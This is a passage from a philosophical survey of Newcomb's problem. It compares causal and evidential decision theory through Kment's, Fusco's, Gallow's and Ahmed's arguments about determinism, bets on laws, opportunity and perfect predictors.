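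This changes the advice about Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99 percent accurate and the chooser thinks the two acts equally likely. According to Kment, a chooser who is certain that the past and the laws do not determine the act should value one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. A chooser who is certain that they do determine it should value one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. If the accuracy and the even odds are the same under both hypotheses, one-boxing has the higher average value once the chooser's credence in predetermination exceeds about 0.1 percent. Few people are that sure their choices are undetermined, so most two-boxers who adopt Kment's theory will have to start one-boxing.

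Kment accepts that he must reject the usual dominance argument, and he thinks Billy's bet gives an independent reason to do so. He also considers the objection that his theory's values change abruptly at determinism. If the past makes one of the acts 99.99 percent likely, the values are still $500,000 and $501,000. They change to $990,000 and $11,000 only when the past determines the act. He replies that this change follows from evaluating each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the unaffected facts. That assumption rules out nothing if both acts are open, but it rules out half the possibilities if the past has determined the act. This explains the change, but it will reassure only someone who already accepts the assumption.

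The theory can also recommend denying a law that is probably true. In one of Kment's examples, there is a 60 percent chance that L is true and determines that the chooser denies it, a 10 percent chance that L is true and determines that the chooser affirms it, and a 30 percent chance that L is false and both options are open. L is therefore 70 percent likely to be true. To evaluate affirming L, Kment sets aside the first possibility, which gives L a probability of 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. To evaluate denying L, he sets aside the second, which gives the falsity of L a probability of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. Because 1/3 is greater than 1/4, he concludes that the chooser should deny L. He finds this plausible on reflection, but it is a surprising result for a theory meant to rule out bets against the laws.

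### Fusco and credences that change during deliberation

Fusco tries to keep both answers that Elga says causalists want. Her defence relies on how causal values can change with a chooser's credences about their own act, as they do for the traveller in Death in Damascus.

She illustrates this with a friendlier predictor. Someone who lives in Hoboken can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. The predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted they would stay and $15 in Secaucus if it predicted they would go. A person who is 75 percent confident of staying values staying at 0.75 × 10 = $7.50 and going at 0.25 × 15 = $3.75. But on the bus they would become more confident that the $15 is waiting, and by the time they arrived they would be sure they chose well. In Brian Skyrms's version of causal decision theory, the chooser moves step by step towards whichever option currently looks better,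 which here is staying. Fusco prefers a more permissive rule that allows any act that still looks best once the chooser is nearly certain of performing it.

Fusco applies the same idea to Elga's problems. A chooser may start both problems with the same credences, but the prizes differ, so deliberation can change those credences in different directions. Someone deciding whether to bet on D can become confident that they will raise their hand, while someone facing the boxes can become confident that they won't. The chooser's credences when they act then differ between the two problems, and she argues that Elga's proof does not apply in that case.

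If the chooser faces both problems at once, the prizes add up. Not raising the hand then dominates only if the transparent box contains more than the prize for betting correctly on D. If the box contains $1,000 and the prize is $2,000, a causalist can raise their hand, because this is no longer a Newcomb problem.

This defence has a gap. Elga's proof excludes the pair of answers for *every* set of credences, including those the chooser ends up with when betting on D. Fusco also holds that two-boxing has the higher causal value whatever the chooser's credences about the act. Together, these claims imply that raising the hand never has the higher causal value in the bet on D, however much the credences change. The example of affirming or denying L shows the same thing, because with 99 percent confidence in L, denying it is better by 0.01 for every value of s. To get both answers, the chooser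 would also have to suppose the acts differently in the two problems. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the chooser had acted otherwise, but the answer to Elga seems to depend on it.

### Other replies and their costs

Joyce questions whether someone whose act is already determined has a decision to make. According to Kment, Joyce replies that the chooser should consider only the cases in which L is false, because if L is true, one of the two options is impossible, even though the chooser doesn't know which. Causal decision theory's advice then looks reasonable again.

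Kment's objection uses a bet on determinism. Betting for it pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. Someone who ignored the deterministic cases would bet against determinism to win $1, even if they were almost certain that it was true.

Sandgren and Williamson propose a smaller change. They exclude an outcome if the chooser is certain that the act could produce it only by breaking the actual laws, and then rescale the remaining probabilities. This removes the $10 win and the $10 loss from Billy's table, so Suzie takes Bet 2. But they acknowledge that it does not help with affirming or denying L. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, they attribute that problem to the standard way of assessing counterfactuals, on which deterministic laws would be different if the chooser acted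 differently. One of their remedies is to allow impossible worlds, where the past and the laws stay the same but the chooser does something that they rule out.

Kment argues that even the combined theory fails if the bets also involve a coin. Let P again be the proposition that the past and the actual laws determine that the arm stays down, and suppose a coin tossed yesterday had a 40 percent chance of heads. Raising the arm wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and not raising it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Either act could lawfully lead to winning or to losing, so Sandgren and Williamson have no outcome to remove. If p is the credence in P, they value raising the arm at 0.6p + 0.4 and not raising it at 0.6p. But a chooser who is certain of determinism knows that raising the arm will win only if the coin landed heads, which has a 40 percent chance, while not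 raising it will win if the coin landed tails, which has a 60 percent chance.

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, offers an account of counterfactuals on which a different choice would have involved neither a broken law nor different initial conditions. This would let the causalist hold fixed everything that seems to be beyond the chooser's control, although the past, the laws and the different choice cannot all be true together. Schwarz reviews the proposal in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* and is not convinced.

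The exact wording of the bet matters too. Gallow considers a version by the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which the proposition concerns whatever laws hold and not the actual laws by name. In Suzie's terms, winning $10 by raising her hand is now a contradiction, so even the causal calculation gives it no weight. If she is going to raise her hand, however, lowering it would have required a miracle. The laws would then not have determined that she lowered it, and she would have lost $10. The causal values become:

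U(Bet 1) = −1

U(Bet 2) = d × 1 + (1 − d) × (−10) = 11d − 10

Bet 2 is better if d is above 9/11 (about 82 percent). A causal chooser who expects to lower her hand will lower it and win a dollar, while one who expects to raise it will raise it and lose a dollar. Gallow urges caution before calling the second chooser irrational. If she is confident that she will raise her hand and that the payouts are outside her control, she is also confident that Bet 2 would cost her $9 more.

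### Whether to keep two-boxing

An evidential decision theorist can conclude that giving weight to outcomes the chooser has ruled out can lead to a sure loss when a sure gain is available. A belief in determinism is enough to produce such a case. On this view, anyone who takes Bet 2 simply because it is certain to win should also one-box against a perfect predictor, since one-boxing is certain to bring the million.

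But a person can take Bet 2 for a different reason. Suzie could win $10 with Bet 1 only by doing something that the past and the laws rule out, whereas a chooser who takes both boxes would find the million if the predictor had made a mistake. A causalist may think that only the second possibility deserves any weight, even if the chooser is certain that neither will occur.

Some accounts of counterfactuals support this combination. Gallow describes philosophers who hold the past fixed only on the scale of everyday objects. On their view, if Suzie had acted differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have differed very slightly at the microscopic level, and no law would have been broken. They can therefore take Bet 2 and affirm L. The money in an opaque box is an everyday object, so they can hold the box's contents fixed when they consider choosing differently, and take both boxes.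 They would one-box in Elga's version, where the million depends on the exact initial conditions, but his proof does not show that they must one-box with an ordinary predictor.

This position has its own problems. It implies that people have some influence over the microscopic past, and Ahmed thinks that a theory on which every act influences its own remote causes is no longer a theory of causation. It also recommends the losing option in Kment's bet on yesterday's actual state.

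Other causalists may prefer to accept Bet 1. A friend who knows that P is true expects Suzie to lower her hand and win $1, and thinks raising it would have won her $10. A friend who knows that P is false expects her to raise it and lose $1, and thinks lowering it would have lost her $10. Both friends think Bet 1 is better. A causalist who trusts Nozick's well-wisher in Newcomb's problem can trust these friends too, and accept that a rational chooser will sometimes pick a bet she is certain to lose.

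## Whether the excluded outcome was ever open to the chooser

One-boxers also object that two-boxers lose money for certain. Against a perfect predictor, every one-boxer leaves with $1,000,000 and every two-boxer with $1,000. One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They argue that a good theory of choice should not reliably leave its followers poorer than the people who reject it.

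If the predictor is right only 90 percent of the time, some choices defy the prediction. Suppose 100 people take one box and 100 take both, and the error rate is the same for each group. The predictor is then wrong about 10 people in each.

| | 90 percent accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 90 get $1,000,000, 10 get nothing | All get $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxers | 90 get $1,000, 10 get $1,001,000 | All get $1,000 |
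| One-boxers' average | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxers' average | $101,000 | $1,000 |

When the predictor is 90 percent accurate, the richest people are the ten in every hundred two-boxers whose choice it predicts wrongly, and they account for $100,100 of the two-boxers' average payoff. With a perfect predictor, there are no such two-boxers, and every one-boxer gets a thousand times as much as any two-boxer.

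These averages are just the values of V. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, therefore objects that "choose the act with the best average return" assumes evidential decision theory instead of supporting it. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which is that one-boxers end up richer because they choose rationally and two-boxers don't. A perfect predictor makes the gap in wealth more striking but doesn't show that this explanation is right.

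Elga (2019), in *Newcomb University*, turns the taunt into a short play. Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets that scan the brains of people who approach. If an outlet predicts a touch, it shocks anyone who touches it and gives a slightly worse shock, from a distance, to anyone who doesn't. If it predicts no touch, it shocks nobody and plays a pleasant melody when touched. Touching is better whichever prediction the outlet has made, so Causey touches every outlet. He always gets a shock and, as far as he knows, nobody has ever heard the melody, while passers-by who leave the outlets alone are never shocked.

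In the next scene, an evidential professor prepares to fire a stun gun at a visitor for the visitor's own good. Last week, a machine gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that the professor would not fire, so firing is excellent evidence that the visitor was not shocked then. Both professors seem mad, but their situations have the same structure, and hardly any decision theorist condemns both. Elga suspects that details such as the ordinary-looking outlets mislead us about at least one of the professors. If so, we should give little weight to the ridicule in the taunt.

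### The opportunity reply

Lewis answered for the two-boxers: "When we made our choices, there were no millions to be had." The predictor had kept the money for people it expected to choose irrationally. Lewis quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrationality will be richly rewarded. He preferred "pre-rewarded", since the money goes into the box before the choice and the choice does not cause it.

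Slezak (2005) objects in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* that if so-called irrationality brings riches, it must be rational to act that way. As Lewis's word "pre-rewarded" implies, however, the reward is settled before the choice. A person who could still influence the prediction would have an excellent reason to become a one-boxer, but someone already facing the boxes can no longer do anything to earn the reward.

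Wells supports the reply with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the usual ones, but the million depends on whether an observer judged yesterday that the chooser has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always gets a million. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is richer because of eye colour, and still gives up $1,000 every month by leaving the second box. Wells thinks that if Newcomb's predictor looks for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have, that property plays the same role as blue eyes.

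The comparison shows that richer people are not always more rational. But Green knows her eye colour before she chooses, so she would learn nothing new about the money by taking one box. Wells notes that evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb. Someone facing a perfect predictor may have no way to find out whether they have the neural property except by choosing, and one-boxers think the wealth of other one-boxers matters in that situation.

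Lewis considered the argument a standoff. His three-case proof showed that no predictor could announce a policy of rewarding choices that are irrational by evidential standards, so he could not make one-boxers appreciate his reply from their own position.

With a 90 percent accurate predictor, the reply doesn't apply to everyone. Ten of the 100 two-boxers did have a million to win, and ten of the one-boxers didn't. Causalists can use these exceptions to compare people who faced the same contents, and in both groups the two-boxers got $1,000 more. Among those with a full box, two-boxers got $1,001,000 and one-boxers got $1,000,000. Among those with an empty box, two-boxers got $1,000 and one-boxers got nothing.

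If the predictor is perfect, every two-boxer can say that the million was never available to them, because their opaque box was already empty. But we can no longer compare one-boxers and two-boxers whose opaque boxes had the same contents, because every one-boxer's is full and every two-boxer's is empty. A causal decision theorist can still say that each one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer by taking both boxes, but can't cite anyone who took both and found the opaque box full.

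### Two senses of an available outcome

Whether two-boxers ever had a chance at the million depends on what makes an outcome available. An outcome might be available if it is compatible with everything the chooser is certain of, or if the chooser could obtain it by some act, given what is already in the box.

| Outcome | Compatible with the chooser's certainties? | Obtainable if the box is full? | Obtainable if the box is empty? |
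|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, get $1,000,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two-box, get $1,001,000 | No | Yes | No |
| Two-box, get $1,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| One-box, get $0 | No | No | Yes |

Under evidential decision theory, an outcome is open if it is compatible with what the chooser is certain of. With a perfect predictor, that leaves $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Under causal decision theory, an outcome is open if the chooser could obtain it given what is already in the opaque box. The choice is then either between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 or between nothing and $1,000, and the chooser doesn't know which.

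If an outcome is available only when it is compatible with what the chooser is certain of, $1,001,000 is available to nobody. If it is available whenever some act would have obtained it, every one-boxer could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, but no two-boxer could have had it, because their opaque box was empty.

Spencer reports in *Classical Philosophical Arguments* that Ahmed has two technical terms for opportunities, which roughly match these senses. A person has a C-opportunity to win a prize if their act wins it, or if acting differently would have won it or had a real chance of winning it. They have an E-opportunity if their confidence of getting the prize depends on what they currently intend to do. Against a perfect predictor, an undecided chooser's confidence of getting exactly $1,000,000 is 1 if they intend to one-box and carry it out, and 0 if they intend to two-box. Their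 confidence of getting $1,001,000 is 0 either way. So two-boxers had an E-opportunity to win the million, and Ahmed thinks E-opportunities are the kind that matter when we compare how well people have done.

Spencer objects that we could then improve people's opportunities by deceiving them. If poor people cannot become rich, convincing them that hard work will make them rich gives them only an E-opportunity. Ahmed could answer this by counting only well-founded beliefs, since the belief that one-boxers get the million is true. But Spencer also thinks that a person choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 clearly has better opportunities than a person choosing between nothing and $1,000. Better information about the predictor does not remove that difference.

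### An argument from Frankfurt cases

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) attacks the opportunity reply with examples from the free will debate. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be morally responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and is ready to force him if he decides against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones seems fully responsible even though he had no alternative.

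Ahmed uses a later kind of example, in which Black can act before Jones decides. Jones votes for Obama or McCain by pressing a button marked O or M. A chip monitors his brain activity for a neural pattern that always appears a few seconds before anyone decides to press M, and sometimes appears without that decision following. If the chip detects the pattern, Black makes Jones choose Obama. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for Obama on his own. Defenders of Frankfurt usually say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

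Ahmed then changes the example in steps:

- Black can only watch the chip's readings and cannot intervene. Jones now has an opportunity to vote for McCain, because watching him takes nothing away.
- Black can intervene, but only on the voting machine. If the pattern appears, he reprograms the machine to record a vote for Obama whichever button Jones presses. Jones can press M, but he can't cast a vote for McCain.
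- The machine pays money instead of recording votes. Pressing O pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing. If the pattern appears, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones knows all this, presses O and gets $1,000.

The last version is a Newcomb problem, with M for one-boxing and O for two-boxing. Black has arranged things so that Jones cannot press M without getting the million, just as he arranged the voting machine so that Jones could not vote for McCain. But Jones can press M, so he can get the million. He therefore had the opportunity that two-boxers say they lacked.

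Black's method is perfect only for people who press M. The pattern can also appear in someone who goes on to press O, and that person gets $1,001,000. Only one mismatch outcome, pressing M and getting nothing, has probability zero. This is enough for Ahmed's argument, which depends on a guarantee only for one-boxers.

Ahmed argues that Jones could have pressed M even if the pattern was missing from his brain, since he could have waited and pressed it later. He adds that a person's own earlier brain state may not remove an opportunity in the way that another person's interference does. He also thinks the argument still holds if the pattern is only *nearly* always present before someone presses M. If Black locks Jones in a room with a combination lock that has 100 million settings, Jones might guess the code, but nobody would seriously say that he has an opportunity to leave.

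A causalist will reply that if Jones had pressed M, he would have got nothing, because Black had not detected the pattern and had added no money. Ahmed accepts this for C-opportunities. But the same reasoning applies to the voting example. Black was not interfering, and if we hold that fixed, Jones would have succeeded if he had voted for McCain. Causalists who rely on C-opportunities must therefore deny that Black took away Jones's opportunity to vote for McCain.

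That is a problem for anyone who accepts the usual account of these examples, but not for a causalist who never accepted it. Ahmed claims only that if Black deprives Jones of an opportunity in the voting example, two-boxers can't use a lack of opportunity as an excuse in the money example.

He then asks, more tentatively, whether lacking a C-opportunity excuses anyone. In Frankfurt's original example, Jones has no C-opportunity to act otherwise, because Black would force him after he decided, yet Jones still seems responsible. Perhaps two-boxers are likewise responsible for their own poverty. But being responsible for an act doesn't make it irrational. Two-boxers can take full responsibility for taking both boxes and still deny that doing so cost them a million.

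Ahmed also mentions a moral version of Newcomb's problem by William MacAskill. The opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent one holds a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame someone who takes both boxes. The example is persuasive, but largely because the stakes are so high. A causal chooser with even a one in a million suspicion that the choice affects the opaque box would leave the gum, if they value saving one child more than a stick of gum.

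### When the opportunities are equal

Lewis looked for a predictor that would leave one-boxers poor by their own standards. Wells instead offers a case in which a fair coin decides what everyone can win. A box contains a $6,000 cheque if the coin landed heads and a $4,000 invoice if it landed tails. The chooser can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000.

| | Cheque | Invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Take for free | $6,000 | −$4,000 |
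| Buy | $3,000 | −$7,000 |

After the coin lands, a predictor forecasts whether the chooser will buy the box, then sets a light. If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is "free", the light goes on. If the box holds the invoice and the forecast is "buy", the light stays off. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another coin to set the light. The chooser can look at the light for nothing or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

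Suppose the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If the chooser buys the box, the forecast was "buy", and the light can then be on only if the box holds the cheque. Buying and finding the invoice has probability zero. If the chooser takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is 2/3. The same reasoning with the light off gives these values of V:

| | Buy | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
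| Light off | −3,667 | −4,000 |
| Before looking | −2,000 | 1,000 |

An evidential chooser who looks will buy the box whatever the light shows. Before looking, she expects this and would much prefer to take the box for free. So she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, then takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal chooser looks, ignores the light because buying never changes the contents, and takes the box for free, gaining $1,000 on average. Wells shows that an evidential chooser also pays the fee if the predictor is 99 percent accurate.

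In the table, buying is better with the light on and with the light off but worse overall, because people who take the box for free see the light on three times out of four, while buyers see it on only once in four. An evidential chooser who has seen whether the light is on compares herself with other people who saw the same thing, and among them buyers do better. This comparison supports her reasoning after she looks, but she still pays $2,000 to avoid free information.

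Evidential decision theorists can point out that an evidential chooser would lose nothing if she could commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that causal choosers can't bind themselves either, and they still do better. By his own test, though, a plan is an option only for someone certain to carry it out if they try. That plan passes the test for a causal chooser who knows himself but not for an evidential one, so perhaps their opportunities differ. Wells could answer that nothing outside the evidential chooser stops her. After looking, she can still take the box for free, whereas a two-boxer with an empty box can't take a million.

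*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* defends evidential decision theory in another way, arguing that Wells's description can generate four different decision problems and that evidential choosers do at least as well as causal ones in each. If so, the comparison Wells relies on never arises within a single problem.

Causalists also have to explain a case in which everyone has the same opportunity. Spencer alters the Frustrater's choice between two boxes and an envelope containing $40 so that one of the boxes always holds $100. The predictor puts the $100 in the box it expects the chooser not to take, or tosses a coin if it expects them to take the envelope. Everyone could therefore have got $100 by taking the right box. Yet people who take the envelope always get $40, while people who take a box get nothing if the predictor is perfect. A causal chooser who thinks either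 box equally likely to hold the money values each at $50, so they refuse the envelope and can't blame a lack of opportunity when they end up with nothing.

### Whether a perfect predictor leaves a choice

Some philosophers think the trouble goes deeper, because a perfect predictor leaves the chooser with no choice at all. Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit, whom Craig quotes, thought that such a predictor would show free choice to be an illusion, though people would have to go on behaving as if they had it. Don Locke gave an argument for a similar conclusion, which runs roughly as follows:

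1. The predictor has forecast one-boxing, and nobody can change that now.
2. It is impossible for an infallible predictor to forecast one-boxing and the chooser to two-box.
3. Therefore the chooser cannot two-box.

Certainty that the prediction is correct gives the mismatched outcomes probability zero, but it doesn't make them impossible. If nobody can avoid a forecast of one-boxing, and that forecast can't occur without one-boxing, then nobody can avoid one-boxing, but the second premise requires a predictor who *could not* be wrong. Craig draws the same distinction about God's foreknowledge, which he says implies that I *shall* not choose otherwise but doesn't imply that I *could* not.

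For a God who is infallible by nature, Craig accepts the second premise and rejects the first, at least in the sense that matters. On his view, if the chooser had chosen otherwise, God would have believed otherwise. This preserves the chooser's freedom, but a two-boxer can't use the same reasoning, because a different choice would then have meant a different forecast and so different contents in the box.

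Two-boxers can instead appeal to compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier facts determine it. Ahmed quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that people have a real opportunity when their own deliberation is the decisive factor in what happens. A parent may know that a child will pick chocolate over boiled cabbage, but the child still picks it because she likes it. A predictor who reads the chooser's character likewise leaves the deliberation to the chooser, unlike the hypnotist among Mackie's seers, who produces the choice himself. A compatibilist can therefore reject Mackie's verdict that the situation could never occur.

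On this view, a one-boxer could have taken both boxes and, with the contents held fixed, would have received $1,001,000. If the chooser had no choice, that would not help one-boxers either, because neither evidential nor causal decision theory would have any advice to give.

Slezak reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks Newcomb's problem has no right answer because it contains a hidden contradiction like the one in "this sentence is false". If I choose the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts, and the predictor forecasts whatever I choose, then I choose the opposite of what I choose.

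The contradiction arises only for a person set on defying the forecast, like the contrary person in front of the see-through box. An ordinary two-boxer takes both boxes whatever the forecast was, and a perfect predictor can foresee that without paradox. Slezak himself describes how to build a laboratory version. Electrodes would detect the brain activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, and a computer would fill the box or leave it empty in that interval. If people can use this apparatus to choose and collect their money, the set-up isn't contradictory.

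Reuben Stern suggests that the dispute between the two theories is really about the nature of choice. If a chooser can decide in a way the predictor can't foresee, then taking both boxes in that way is no evidence that the opaque box is empty, and it has the higher V. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, answers that this matters only to evidential decision theorists, since causalists recommend both boxes whether or not anyone can foresee the choice. Appealing to such a way of deciding also doesn't help against a perfect predictor, because someone who is certain that the prediction matches their choice can't expect to defy it by choosing in an unusual way.
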